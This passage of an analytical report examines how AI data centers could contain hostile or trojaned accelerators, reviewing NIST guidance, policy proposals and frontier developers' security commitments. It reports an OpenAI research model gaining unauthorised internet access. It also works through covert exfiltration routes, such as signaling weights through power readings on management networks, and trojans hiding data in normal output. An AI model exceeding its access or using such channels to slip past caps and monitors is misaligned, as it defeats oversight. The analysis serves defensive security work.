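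The Pentagon's small orders were also a cause, alongside security rules. It buys many kinds of chip in small numbers, while a modern design can cost up to a billion dollars and must sell in huge numbers to recover that. According to the National Academies, even an increase in orders from 10,000 to 100,000 chips would be too small to matter, and the department would struggle to design competitive chips even if a modern factory made them for free. An AI developer that orders hundreds of thousands of accelerators has far more influence over a chip maker than the Pentagon ever had. It might get better access to designs and production records, particularly if it designs its own accelerators, as Google does.

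The program's defenders can reply that it was never meant to supply most military chips. For two decades it has let the government manufacture classified designs without building its own factories. Coleman's panel also credited it with showing that independent assessors can work alongside a commercial manufacturer. The panel recommended keeping the program to protect secrecy and adding evidence-based checks for integrity. The most sensitive military parts are often specialized, sell in small numbers and stay in service for decades, so an older manufacturing process can be good enough.

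Nobody can judge from the public record how well the program has kept out trojans. The absence of a famous case is weak evidence, because the program didn't systematically verify finished chips and the government would probably classify any discovery. The panel also knew of no military program that had made reducing the risk its priority regardless of cost, so even the Pentagon's strictest practice may fall short of what an SL5 developer would want.

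Both readings seem right, but about different parts. This kind of assurance failed for products that had to match the best commercial chips but has been workable for other parts.

### The parts of a cluster that could use it

The device that caps outgoing data resembles the second kind of part. A site would need only a few, and they could be simple and stay in service for years. The cap is so low that an old factory could make the chip that enforces it. An old factory could also make a chip that stores keys, or one that picks each token from the probabilities an accelerator supplies.

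Encryptors between data centers are a less clear case, because they handle much more traffic and may need a newer manufacturing process. They are still far less complex than an accelerator, and governments have long given them special treatment. A reader's comment on Schneier's *Levels of Assurance for DoD Microelectronics* (2022) summarizes an NSA example in which an airplane's encrypted communications get the highest level of assurance, its flight controls the middle one and its ground speed sensor the lowest. By the same logic, an AI cluster's boundary device would warrant higher assurance than its cooling sensors.

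For these parts, a developer could also use a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuit the buyer configures after purchase. The NSA has published guidance on FPGAs for all three levels of assurance, and has covered the highest level since 2023. A hostile factory would find it harder to tailor an attack to an FPGA, because it doesn't know what the chip will be used for. The factory could still add a general backdoor, and the buyer would have to protect the configuration file and the software that produces it.

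A trusted 12 nm plant could even make the independent chips for the server that recomputes a model's answers, because those chips don't need to be fast. But somebody would have to pay for the design, and ordinary CPUs might be cheaper.

Commercial demand for boundary hardware already exists. Fortinet, which makes network security equipment, has chosen Intel to produce its security processor. A commercial firewall processor does far more than the simple, fixed-function devices RAND recommends, so a developer would probably need its own design.

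The accelerator, its memory and the fastest network switches don't fit the pattern, because they have to keep up with the commercial state of the art. Ordinary host processors partly fit it, since Intel can make modern ones in the United States.

The SL5 Standard notes that a private developer can use the accredited service only as a government contractor. But GlobalFoundries sells several grades of protection, from its own commercial safeguards to the full government standard. A developer could order a boundary chip under the commercial grade and apply the evidence-based method itself. It would own the design, so no supplier could withhold the circuit blocks, and it could focus most of its effort on design, packaging and testing, the stages where the panel found the greatest risk.

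## US guidance and proposed national programs for AI data centers

The Pentagon's chip rules apply to parts it orders for itself. Private AI data centers run on commercial accelerators, for which the federal government has so far issued mostly advice. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for new technical standards for high-security AI data centers. NIST's *Securing AI Data Center* announced a July 2026 workshop on these standards, which the agency organized with the Defense Department's supercomputing program.

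### NIST's draft on the computing environment

The first result is a short draft, SP 800-239, titled *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026). It compares AI data centers with scientific supercomputers, lists the threats that follow from the differences, and suggests defenses. Tomlinson works at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), NIST's office for AI testing and standards. The comment period ended on September 25, 2026, and no final version seems to have appeared since.

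The draft covers only what NIST calls the computing environment, meaning access, management, computation and storage. It leaves the building, the power and cooling controls, the staff and the supply chain to a related project, so the federal work that would deal most directly with tampered chips is still to come.

Guo and Tomlinson nevertheless warn that attackers, including states, target accelerators, servers and network equipment to install backdoors, steal intellectual property or enable sabotage. They blame the rush for AI hardware, which has shortened development cycles and left a supply chain that is "high-volume, concentrated, and poorly secured". Like RAND, they cite real cases of software attacks but none of hardware attacks.

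Their paragraph on accelerators covers flaws in chips that nobody has tampered with. If an accelerator doesn't clear its memory after a job, the next customer may be able to read what is left. Researchers have also shown that "Rowhammer" attacks work on GPUs. These attacks read the same memory cells so often that bits in neighboring cells flip, which can ruin a model's accuracy.

Sorted by whether they would survive a hostile accelerator, the draft's main defenses look like this:

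| Defense | Approach | If the accelerator is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware root of trust | Assurance | Fails inside the accelerator, though a separate one can still check the host's firmware |
| Confidential computing | Assurance | Fails |
| Zero trust | Containment | Protects other machines, but the accelerator already has the weights |
| Rate-limited gateways | Containment | Hold if the gateway is honest |
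| Air gap at some sites | Containment | Holds |
| Logging and anomaly detection | Containment | Catches only what shows up in traffic or logs |
| Redundant computation against faulty chips | Either | Can expose wrong results, unless the second chip has the same trojan |

Zero trust is a design principle under which a system checks every user, device and request, even those already inside the network. Guo and Tomlinson contrast it with "nurturing trust", their heading for roots of trust and confidential computing, and advise operators to combine the two. This is close to the choice between containing a chip and verifying that it can be trusted, but they don't say in the draft which approach to rely on if the two conflict. They claim that zero trust keeps an attacker from stealing the model even if one component is compromised. That is reasonable for a hacked storage server but wrong for an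 accelerator that holds the weights in readable form, because the accelerator doesn't need to request them.

The rate limit would do the most against a hostile accelerator, but the draft covers it in one sentence, which says that some high-security data centers can limit the rate of their incoming and outgoing gateways. The draft gives no figure, doesn't relate the limit to the size of the weights, and doesn't call for hardware to enforce it. It mentions rate limiting again as an ordinary feature of the gateway that handles customers' requests, alongside token counting. Such a limit typically stops one customer from overloading the service, but the total data sent to all customers can still be enormous.

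NIST's draft mentions air gaps in a passage about privacy law, as something operators sometimes need to keep their training data clean and compliant. The draft also treats training across several data centers as normal practice. It describes Microsoft's dedicated fiber network between sites and warns that attackers could intercept the traffic. The SL5 Standard's cap could rule out such training. NIST is writing for the whole industry, much of which couldn't operate under that cap.

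### Faulty chips and a side door

Two of the threats in the draft have implications for untrusted silicon that Guo and Tomlinson don't draw out.

The first is silent data corruption, in which a processor miscalculates without reporting an error. Many defective chips pass the manufacturers' tests and reach data centers. Google looks for them by screening its hardware, checking results in software and building in redundancy. These checks are meant for accidental defects, but a trojan that occasionally corrupts a calculation would produce the same symptoms, so they might expose it too. That would partly fill the gap that RAND and the SL5 Standard leave on sabotage.

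Engineers who expect a certain number of bad chips will probably replace a faulty one without investigating, so they could mistake sabotage for an ordinary failure. An operator worried about a state attacker would want to keep the failed chips and look for patterns, such as errors that cluster in one production batch or affect one kind of calculation.

The second is the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer on each server's motherboard. It lets administrators restart and repair the server remotely, works even when the operating system doesn't, and has its own network. Guo and Tomlinson treat it as a target for hackers, who could use it to alter firmware. It could also carry data past a cap, because it reports the server's temperature, fan speed and power draw, and an accelerator can change its power draw by doing more work or pausing.

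Suppose the controllers report each accelerator's power draw once a second, and a spy reading the reports can distinguish 16 levels. Each accelerator could then send log₂ 16 = 4 bits a second. Ten thousand of them could send 5 kilobytes a second, or about 158 GB a year, which is three times what RAND's SL4 limit would allow for a one-terabyte model. The true rate would be lower because real jobs also change the power draw, and the spy would need access to the management network or to wherever the reports end up. But a single accelerator could send a 32-byte encryption key in about a minute. A cap on outgoing data should therefore cover the management network too, and an operator could round the readings or report them less often.

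### The overlay for supercomputers

Guo and Tomlinson intend to build NIST's guidance for AI data centers on an earlier document for supercomputers, SP 800-234. Like the SL5 Standard, SP 800-234 is an overlay on NIST's general catalog of security controls. Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026) published the final version in May, with co-authors from the Los Alamos, Sandia and Livermore laboratories, NASA and several universities. It starts from the catalog's "moderate" selection of controls and adds advice on 60 of them.

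*High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025), published as a draft for comment, gives no specific advice on the supply chain. The draft includes twelve supply-chain controls but keeps NIST's general wording for all of them. It has only two of the SL5 Standard's six controls on trustworthy hardware, those on inspecting components and on counterfeits. It also includes a control on disposing of components, which the SL5 Standard lacks and which would apply to failed accelerators.

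The one added rule for accelerators is that the operator should make sure a chip's memory is clear before the next user gets it. This is good practice if the chip works as specified, but a malicious chip could report that it had cleared its memory while keeping a copy of the contents.

The rest of the draft shows how differently a supercomputing center works from a Weight Enclave:

| Question | Supercomputer overlay (2025 draft) | SL5 Standard |
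|---|---|---|
| May users run their own code? | Yes, where the center's mission calls for it | Only approved and signed programs in the enclave |
| Must machines encrypt traffic among themselves? | Not where it is impractical; a private network can serve instead | Accelerators must encrypt everything they send each other |
| How much data may leave? | Connections may need to support large flows | So little that copying the weights takes impractically long |
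| What happens at inspection? | Tools may examine a copy while the original passes | The cap applies whatever the data contains |

These choices suit a laboratory whose scientists write their own programs and take home large results. They offer little protection against a hostile accelerator. Inspecting a copy of the traffic can reveal a theft but can't stop it. Without internal encryption, a monitor could in principle read what accelerators send each other, which it couldn't do under the SL5 design. Guo and colleagues don't take advantage of this, and they give the zone with the accelerators, along with storage, the lowest priority for logging because thousands of machines doing the same job produce thousands of nearly identical records.

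### Which rules are binding

CAISI is working on a broader framework for AI data center security, which Tomlinson presented at the July workshop. NIST's program for the event also included a working session on the supply chain and a talk by Luis Cosio of the SL5 Task Force on "AI705", which adapts the intelligence community's rules for rooms where classified information is handled to AI data centers. No text of the CAISI framework seems to be public, so it is not yet known whether it will set any test for accelerators.

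None of these documents is law. NIST's publications are voluntary for private organizations, and they don't apply to national security systems unless the officials in charge of those systems agree. A classified AI cluster could therefore follow stricter rules that might not be public.

NIST's guidance often becomes mandatory for federal contractors. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley Rein, notes that contractors must already implement SP 800-53, the general catalog of security controls, under procurement rules and the government's approval program for cloud services. Some procurements also require SP 800-161, the supply-chain guide that the SL5 Standard relies on. The firm thinks the same could happen to SP 800-239 once it is final. It advises clients to ask NIST for flexibility, so the draft's vague sentence about rate limits may well not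 become more specific.

In section 1513 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, Congress required the Defense Department to write a security framework for the AI systems it buys and to put the requirements into its contracts. The framework must cover supply-chain risk, tampering and theft, among other things. The act leaves the department to decide what evidence about a chip would satisfy the requirements.

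In January 2025, President Biden ordered agencies to attach security conditions to AI data centers on federal land and to require their developers to buy some chips made in the United States. President Trump revoked the order that July.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| SP 800-239 | Draft guidance | Nobody |
| SP 800-234 | Final guidance | Nobody, unless an agency or contract adopts it |
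| CAISI framework | In preparation | Nobody |
| SP 800-53 and SP 800-161 | Guidance that contracts can make binding | Federal agencies and many of their contractors |
| Defense authorization act, section 1513 | Law | The Defense Department, and AI suppliers through their contracts |
| Federal Communications Commission's Covered List | Regulation | Makers and sellers of the listed equipment |

The last of these comes closest to a general rule about hardware. The commission lists communications equipment that it considers a security risk, and Wiley Rein counts the additions to this list among the bans on foreign-made equipment used in data centers. The commission lists equipment by maker and origin, without testing individual devices, and the list doesn't apply to accelerators from American companies.

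Some groups want the government to go further and treat AI as critical infrastructure, the category that includes power grids and hospitals. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) says that data centers miss out on federal coordination because they lack this status under the presidential memorandum that governs it. In August, *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) reported on another call for the designation, with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in the lead. The status would give companies access to federal services and tools. That could matter for chips, because RAND thought that a developer would need the government's help to find suppliers it could trust, but access to help would not amount to a rule about hardware.

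No federal law seems to require a private developer to show that its accelerators haven't been tampered with, or to build its clusters on the assumption that they have. Three research institutes have proposed programs that would change at least part of this.

### A national sprint to SL5

The most ambitious proposal is a national security sprint to give the United States the ability to protect AI systems at SL5. Sella Nevo, lead author of RAND's 2024 report, calls for it in an essay for the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. The White House would coordinate the work over two to three years, and the Defense, Commerce and Energy departments, the NSA and others would carry out parts of it.

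Nevo wants the government to develop the tools for SL5 now and decide later whether anyone has to use them, an approach he calls optionality. He argues that companies won't do this alone because a developer bears only a fraction of the harm from a break-in, and because whichever developer spends heavily on security first falls behind its competitors. His example of the first reason fits hardware trojans well. If a foreign state plants a backdoor for use in wartime, the company doesn't lose profits in peacetime.

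The hardware work has four parts:

- Agencies would release or license military technology for resisting tampering and suppressing stray signals, some of which the government has so far kept to itself. CISA or CAISI would run test sites where specialists attack AI hardware.
- The National Science Foundation and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, would pay for new secure components, better confidential computing and attestation, and protection for whole clusters. They would take each technology at least to level 5 on the government's nine-step readiness scale, at which a prototype works in realistic conditions.
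- The Commerce Department would map the supply chain down to individual components and follow them from the factory to the data center, including the shipping routes on which somebody could tamper with them.
- Depending on what the map shows, the government might draw up lists of trusted suppliers, oversee foreign components, invest in domestic production and keep a strategic reserve of critical parts.

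Most of this is supply-chain assurance. Tracking shipments would help against tampering in transit, but not at the factory. The reserve would protect against a blockade more than against a trojan. It could even concentrate the risk, since a single tampered batch might stay in storage until the country needed it in an emergency.

Nevo's containment measures appear under personnel security, where he lists limits on data flow and air-gapped access as protection against employees who might steal or alter the weights. Both would also hinder a hostile accelerator. The facilities he proposes would presumably contain one too, if they followed RAND's benchmarks. His plan has three stages: a feasibility study, small pilot sites that run finished models but don't train new ones from scratch, and then full-scale SL5 data centers that the government would own and run with private partners, like the Energy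 Department's laboratories. RAND's design of August 2026 would fit the second stage.

Nevo expects full-scale construction to cost tens of billions of dollars. He gives no figure for the hardware research and no date for each stage, so the two to three years for the coordinated effort doesn't necessarily mean that a full-scale site would be running by then. In the meantime, he wants the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA to attack important AI systems every quarter, using the methods of a foreign intelligence service. Letting these teams plant a rigged accelerator would directly test whether a site could contain one, but the essay doesn't go into that much detail.

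### A standard, research money and a move away from China

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy proposes a program that sounds less expensive in *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*. Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich based the paper on interviews with and other input from 21 experts in cyber and hardware security. They identify three kinds of attack that defenders neglect: reading secrets from a chip's power use or radio emissions, tampering with hardware before installation, and moving the weights out after gaining access. They stress that tampering can involve cables, cooling and power systems as well as computers.

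The paper makes four recommendations to Western governments. The first is to develop a security standard for AI data centers, starting with today's best practice and rising in phases to a level that stops state attackers. The second is to fund research on neglected defenses. The third is to exchange reports of break-ins and near misses with AI companies. The fourth is to find out which components now come from China and shift their production to more trusted places.

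Grunewald and Brass Gershovich propose that NIST write the standard with CAISI, the NSA and others, which is roughly what has begun to happen. DARPA would create two program manager posts, one for the security of AI hardware and one for the physical supply chain. A DARPA program manager typically has a budget and considerable freedom to commission research, so two posts could have more effect than one might expect. They also suggest small-business grants and prizes.

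Research to reduce how much information chips leak through their emissions would protect against eavesdroppers, but not against a malicious chip designer, who could leave the protection out. The research on preventing weight theft could do more to address untrusted chips if it produced better ways to limit or check outgoing data. Sharing intelligence would also help, because a company that learns of a tampered product can check its own data centers for it.

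### Gaps in the standards that already exist

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) largely takes the hardware as it is. It checks whether the assumptions behind the most widely used security standards, including NIST's catalog and the international ISO 27001, hold in a data center where a single owner trains frontier models. Its main finding is that these standards were not written for such data centers, although many of their controls still apply.

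Several of the gaps matter for untrusted chips. Ordinary security tools inspect traffic that enters or leaves a data center or crosses between its internal zones. In a training cluster, most traffic runs among the accelerators, over links where a defender can't inspect or block anything. A trojan could use these links to gather pieces of a model from many chips onto one.

The foundation observes that the small number of hardware vendors weakens buyers' bargaining power. This is a problem for the SL5 Standard and every other plan that relies on a contract with the chip maker. Outside classified sites, existing standards rarely require protection against stray emissions. They also don't account for the fact that checkpoints, the copies of a model that engineers save during training, are complete and portable.

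As an interim solution, the foundation recommends an overlay based on the "high" selection of controls in NIST's catalog, whereas the supercomputer overlay starts from "moderate". This matters for chips because only the high selection includes NIST's controls on tamper resistance. The foundation also recommends that operators isolate the management network and treat it as the most sensitive network in the building, vet their firmware suppliers, and restrict access to checkpoints. Isolating the management network would close most of the route through the power readings. Vetting firmware suppliers provides assurance only about the software that runs on the chip.

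### Replace the parts, redesign them or seal the building

The three proposals overlap a good deal, as all three institutes want better standards or tools for protecting weights. They differ most in what the institutes would do first about hardware.

| | IFP | IAPS | Foundation for American Innovation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign components | Map them, list trusted suppliers, perhaps produce more at home | Map them and move production out of China | Vet firmware suppliers |
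| New secure hardware | A broad federal research effort | Two DARPA posts, grants and prizes | New inspection and control points for AI clusters |
| Facilities | Pilot sites, then government-owned SL5 data centers | A standard that rises in phases | An overlay that operators can apply now |

Replacing or redesigning components takes years, and the buyer still has to trust the resulting product. Sealing a facility around accelerators already on sale can start sooner. Nevo's SL5 sites and the foundation's overlay could both be developed this way, but neither proposal starts by assuming that the accelerators are hostile. RAND's August 2026 design and the isolated network in the SL5 Standard come closer to that assumption.

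The case for replacing parts is strongest for Chinese ones. China is one of the few states that could mount an operation at RAND's highest level, and its intelligence services can easily reach factories there. Grunewald and Brass Gershovich also argue that China could withhold the parts in a crisis. They propose that the Commerce Department discourage Chinese components through its powers over foreign technology and through the licenses that companies need to export advanced chips. The licenses would extend the policy to data centers abroad, which they consider especially exposed.

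This policy would not affect accelerators. American companies design the leading accelerators sold in the United States, and TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan. Chinese parts in an AI data center are more likely to be in the power, cooling and cabling systems, or among the smaller components on a circuit board.

Changing those parts can still help against a hostile accelerator, because it may need a second compromised component. An accelerator that signals by varying its power draw needs something to detect the signal, and a compromised power supply with its own network connection would be ideally placed to do so. If the defender has removed that power supply, the signal has no receiver. Replacing Chinese components therefore supports containment, and it matters most for equipment inside the shielded area or on its boundary.

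How much replacing suppliers lowers the risk depends on the new suppliers. In an invented example, if ten independent suppliers each have a 2 percent chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one is compromised is about 18 percent. Moving to suppliers at 0.5 percent each would lower it to about 5 percent. Nobody has published good estimates of the real figures. If the accelerator maker, whose chip holds the weights, had a 2 percent chance of being compromised, replacing other suppliers would not lower that chance.

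A part's origin also does not show whether it has been altered. Grunewald and Brass Gershovich concede that products from outside China may be vulnerable as well. Crypto AG was based in Switzerland, but that did not protect its customers. A Chinese agency that lost its access to a factory in Shenzhen could still recruit an engineer at a design firm in California or a packaging plant in Malaysia. This would be harder and riskier, which is a real gain for the defender. But the buyer of an American-made chip knows only who could most easily have altered it, and still needs evidence about the design and the finished chip to find out whether anyone did.

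## What frontier developers have promised and disclosed

Without binding rules, each developer decides for itself how far to distrust its chips, and outsiders mostly know only what it chooses to publish. Developers have published many promises, which they can usually revise, and have reported some measures as already in place. They have published very few independent checks of their security, and none of those seems to cover the chips.

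### Anthropic's 2025 security standard

In May 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. These are for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education produce chemical or biological weapons. In its report on the activation, Anthropic said the security measures protected model weights against non-state attackers. The measures included limits on outgoing bandwidth, rules for changing systems, control over the software on employees' computers, and a requirement that two people authorize certain actions.

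Of these four, only the bandwidth limit would do much against a hostile accelerator. Anthropic explained that weights are so large that copying them causes unusual traffic, which security systems can block. It expected to lower the limits over time until a thief would find it very difficult to finish before being noticed, "even if an attacker has otherwise significantly compromised our systems". This argument for containment applies whichever component the attacker controls.

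In 2025 this was still a hope. Anthropic doesn't seem to have since published a figure for the limit or said whether separate hardware enforces it, as RAND recommends at SL4. RAND's cap is meant to make theft slow even if nobody notices it, while Anthropic's limit is meant to give an alarm time to go off. A trojan that hid weights in ordinary answers and kept the traffic normal might never trigger that alarm.

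Shortly before the activation, Anthropic narrowed the range of attackers that the standard had to stop. Its policy had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state, a change that Anthropic called minor. The policy counted insiders as sophisticated if they had lasting access to systems that process model weights, or could request temporary access. Read literally, this definition could include the cloud companies' technicians who service the accelerators.

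Anthropic's ASL-3 standard covers only non-state attackers. A spy in a chip factory would probably be working for a state, and isn't an Anthropic insider. ASL-3 was therefore never meant to stop hardware trojans, and it would be unfair to fault it for leaving them out.

Anthropic's earlier plans also gave little attention to chips. In October 2024, Anthropic listed 17 security measures that it was preparing for ASL-3 but did not commit to them. The list covered software suppliers in some detail, with plans to scan every incoming software package and require a record of its origin. The only item on buying hardware covered employees' computers and accessories, which Anthropic would buy directly from vetted manufacturers. Anthropic rented its accelerators from cloud companies and had no GPUs of its own to inspect, which helps explain the omission.

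### The 2026 revision

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in February 2026. The old policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI. Anthropic now argues that some of its earlier commitments make sense only if other companies match them, since it might otherwise fall behind less careful competitors.

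Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. RAND's SL4 appears only among the recommendations, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. It recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for two kinds of model:

- models that can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons
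- models that can automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large research teams in fields such as AI and weapons development

For the second kind, Anthropic wants developers to show that theft of the weights won't make catastrophic harm significantly more likely, even if a "top-tier" state backs the thief. But RAND intends SL5, not SL4, to defend against such states' top-priority operations, and a model that can do AI research by itself would be an obvious target for such an operation. Anthropic's recommendations don't mention SL5, so they seem to fall one level short of the security needed against the strongest attacker they name. However, they allow for stronger or weaker security depending on which capable attackers remain outside a credible safety regime.

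Anthropic's plan for models that automate research is less specific. The company will fund ambitious security research on defending against the world's best-resourced attackers. It will also record its critical development activities and use AI to search the records for threats.

Anthropic comes closer to committing to the industry recommendations if it has built or is about to build such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor will do so soon. In that case, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and deployment if necessary, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. This promise would do little if several companies reached that point at about the same time.

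Neither the plan nor the recommendations mentions chips. RAND's list for SL4 includes an audit of all hardware and a hardware-enforced limit on output, but a developer could claim to be "roughly in line" with SL4 while leaving out either. The audit would be easier to drop, because a developer that doesn't design its own accelerators depends on the vendor for the code.

### Trying out an isolated network

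Anthropic's most relevant work on containment appears in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of public goals on which the company grades itself. *Previous goals*, an archive of earlier versions, shows that in February 2026 the company was considering several "moonshot" security projects. One would simulate research on isolated networks, with a few limited remote connections. Another would study whether confidential computing could protect a model throughout its development. In April, Anthropic chose the isolated-network project and one on verifying a model's outputs. It didn't explain why it left out confidential computing, and may be pursuing that separately.

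In May, Anthropic wrote that early discussions had left it skeptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thinks powerful AI may arrive. It postponed the first phase from May to September and moved staff to more ordinary security improvements.

By October, Anthropic had built prototype environments and was running work in them to measure how much productivity would suffer. It had also listed the controls an isolated network would need and begun putting them into its production systems. It planned to run inference in isolated environments "in the near future". RAND had concluded in August that highly secure facilities were already possible for inference but not for general use, so Anthropic is starting with the use RAND considers feasible.

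Anthropic has disclosed the prototypes but has only promised isolated inference. It also acknowledged that it had not focused on physical security to match, because it prioritized other work. That is reasonable if the aim is to find out whether researchers can work under such restrictions. But defending against a hostile accelerator also requires physical security, because a chip cut off from the internet could still signal by radio to a nearby device.

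The second project addresses sabotage. Anthropic worries that sophisticated attackers might modify a model after training to damage the company's work or make the model serve their own goals. It has built a prototype that checks whether outputs in its production systems come from a particular set of weights. To do this, it began digitally signing all internal token traffic, and the signatures have already exposed one rare, harmless fault.

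A signature proves only that nobody changed a token after the system signed it. If a hostile accelerator produces the wrong token, the system will still sign it. The comparison with the weights could catch this, as long as the checker doesn't depend on the same kind of chip. Anthropic's update doesn't specify what hardware the checker runs on.

In October, Anthropic added goals for the physical security of data centers and for "platform security", part of a package it aims to mostly complete by July 2027. It said it added them because it is building up its own data centers and "bare-metal" deployments, in which a customer's software runs directly on a machine without the cloud provider's usual layer in between. A customer with bare-metal machines must manage more of the firmware and hardware settings itself.

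*Team Pillars*, a guide for job candidates that appears to come from Anthropic but isn't on the company's site, lists a "Platform Hardware Security" team. If the guide is genuine, Anthropic has people working on the subject even though its policy doesn't mention it.

### What Anthropic told investors about its chips

Companies that sell shares to the public in the United States must describe the main risks to their business. Anthropic's October 2026 filing therefore contains more about chips than its safety policy does. Chen (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing puts TSMC, HBM, direct leasing at the center* that the company relies on a few chip and memory makers, mainly in East Asia, for much of its computing power.

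*The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) summarizes the parts of the filing that concern China. Anthropic warns that a conflict or blockade around Taiwan could severely disrupt the supply of advanced chips for years, and that export controls could change the price and terms of computing power. It also describes its model weights as high-value targets for state-sponsored espionage and theft. Zhou's main points include the dependence on chips from a region under threat and the danger of theft by states, but not the possibility that a state might exploit that dependence to steal the weights.

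The filing also shows that Anthropic uses several kinds of accelerator, including Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPU, and GPUs from NVIDIA and AMD (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Anthropic spent years building software that assigns work to different chips, partly to depend less on any one supplier.

This variety protects the supply of computing power but exposes the weights to more chip designers. If copies of the same model ran on all four kinds of chip, and each kind independently had a 10 percent chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one was compromised would be about 34 percent.

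A developer with four kinds of chip can check one kind's results against another's. This would expose a trojan that one design team had inserted. It would be less reliable against a compromised foundry, because TSMC makes most of these chips, whichever company designs them.

Anthropic gets most of its computing power from its competitors Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and it has agreed to use NVIDIA GPUs owned by SpaceX. According to Forlini, Anthropic warns investors that its cloud suppliers may learn about its business from its use of their machines. That warning is about commercial secrets, but a company that owns and maintains the accelerators is also well placed to tamper with them, or to notice if someone else has.

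Under a new program called Anthropic Direct, Anthropic is arranging its own data centers. Outside partners will provide the land, power and buildings and manage the sites, and Anthropic will lease the computing equipment for $125.2 billion over five years. A customer of that size can ask for production records and a say in who services the machines, but there is no public sign that Anthropic has asked for either.

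Leasing accelerators may make it harder to destroy failed ones on site as a precaution, because a tenant would need the owner's consent. The owner might also expect all the working ones back at the end of the lease.

Anthropic may eventually design its own chip. Forkast reports that the company has held early talks with Samsung about making one, in order to rely less on Google's TPUs. Anthropic declined to confirm the talks. It would still have to trust the factory, but a Samsung-made chip would give it an accelerator from a foundry other than TSMC, which would be useful for checking its other chips.

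### OpenAI's trusted accelerators and offline training

OpenAI was early to ask for changes to the accelerator itself. In *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI*, a May 2024 post, it called for six security advances, starting with "trusted computing for AI accelerators". Each GPU would have its own cryptographic identity and could prove that it was genuine and unmodified. A developer could then encrypt weights for particular GPUs, and the weights would stay encrypted until they reached an approved chip. OpenAI acknowledged that the technology was immature and needed investment.

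The proposal would protect model weights from somebody who stole a disk, tapped a cable or took over the host computer. It depends on the accelerator being trustworthy, as do the SL5 Standard's later requirements. In the same post, OpenAI also called for stronger network isolation, including the ability to run AI systems offline, so it was not relying on trusted chips alone.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, its policy on severe risks, required stronger security for models with "High" capability. It described the necessary controls in general terms and didn't use RAND's levels. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that it would design its own accelerators and develop them with the chip company Broadcom. It presented the project mainly as a way to improve performance and secure enough computing power. The project also gives OpenAI a chip design it could inspect, which buyers of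 NVIDIA's GPUs don't have.

OpenAI has since adopted isolation for a different reason, to contain its own models. In September 2026, one of its research models gained limited access to the internet, and the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI reported that frontier training now runs without live internet access. Its strongest models continually test the containment, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

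The isolation is meant to stop OpenAI's own models from reaching the outside world. It would also hinder a hostile accelerator, which would have no internet connection for sending out the weights. But a training job can lack internet access without running in an air-gapped building. If the cluster still exchanges data with the company's other networks, a trojan might be able to send the weights there first. And once training is finished, the weights of a commercial model have to move to servers that handle public requests.

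The emergency stop offers less protection against a trojan. Somebody has to notice a problem before giving the order, and a chip that leaks data by itself may continue after the job's output has stopped. Even if the order cut off all traffic, 35 GB could leak in 35 seconds at one gigabyte a second, a modest speed for a data center. The models that test the containment are probably very good at finding mistakes in its software, but they can't imitate a circuit hidden in the chip.

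### Google DeepMind's thresholds

Google DeepMind ties its recommendations most directly to RAND's scale. Its Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels", points at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. For each of them, the third version of the framework, from September 2025, gives a RAND level with which security should be generally aligned:

| What the model can do | RAND level | Attacker that RAND matches to it |
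|---|---|---|
| Give meaningful help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| Give meaningful help with high-impact cyberattacks | SL2 | The same |
| Systematically change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings | SL2 | The same |
| Substantially accelerate AI development | SL3 | Criminal syndicates, disgruntled employees |
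| Fully automate the work of a team of AI researchers at comparable cost | SL4 | Standard operations of leading state-sponsored groups |

Like Anthropic, Google DeepMind calls for SL4 when a model can automate research, and doesn't call for SL5. The two companies differ more on weapons. Anthropic recommends SL4 for models that could help a well-resourced team develop new chemical or biological weapons, whereas Google DeepMind has only one threshold for such weapons and calls for SL2 there. But that threshold covers users less capable than a well-resourced team, and Anthropic asks only for precautions against opportunistic theft at its own lower threshold.

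These levels are recommendations for the whole field as well as a guide for Google. Google DeepMind argues that strong security at one company has much less value if others with similar models don't adopt it, which is close to the reasoning behind Anthropic's revision.

The attackers that SL2 and SL3 are meant to stop are unlikely to have a chip maker's help, so Google DeepMind can reasonably leave altered chips out of its framework at those levels. At SL4, RAND's hardware audit would apply. Google could do more of that audit than most developers because it designs its own TPUs, but the framework sets no separate test for them. Google documents its security hardware better as a cloud provider.

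### xAI and Meta

The other large American developers aim lower or are less specific. In its August 2025 risk management framework, xAI, which makes the Grok models, set out to prevent a motivated non-state actor from stealing its models. Such an attacker could hardly alter an accelerator.

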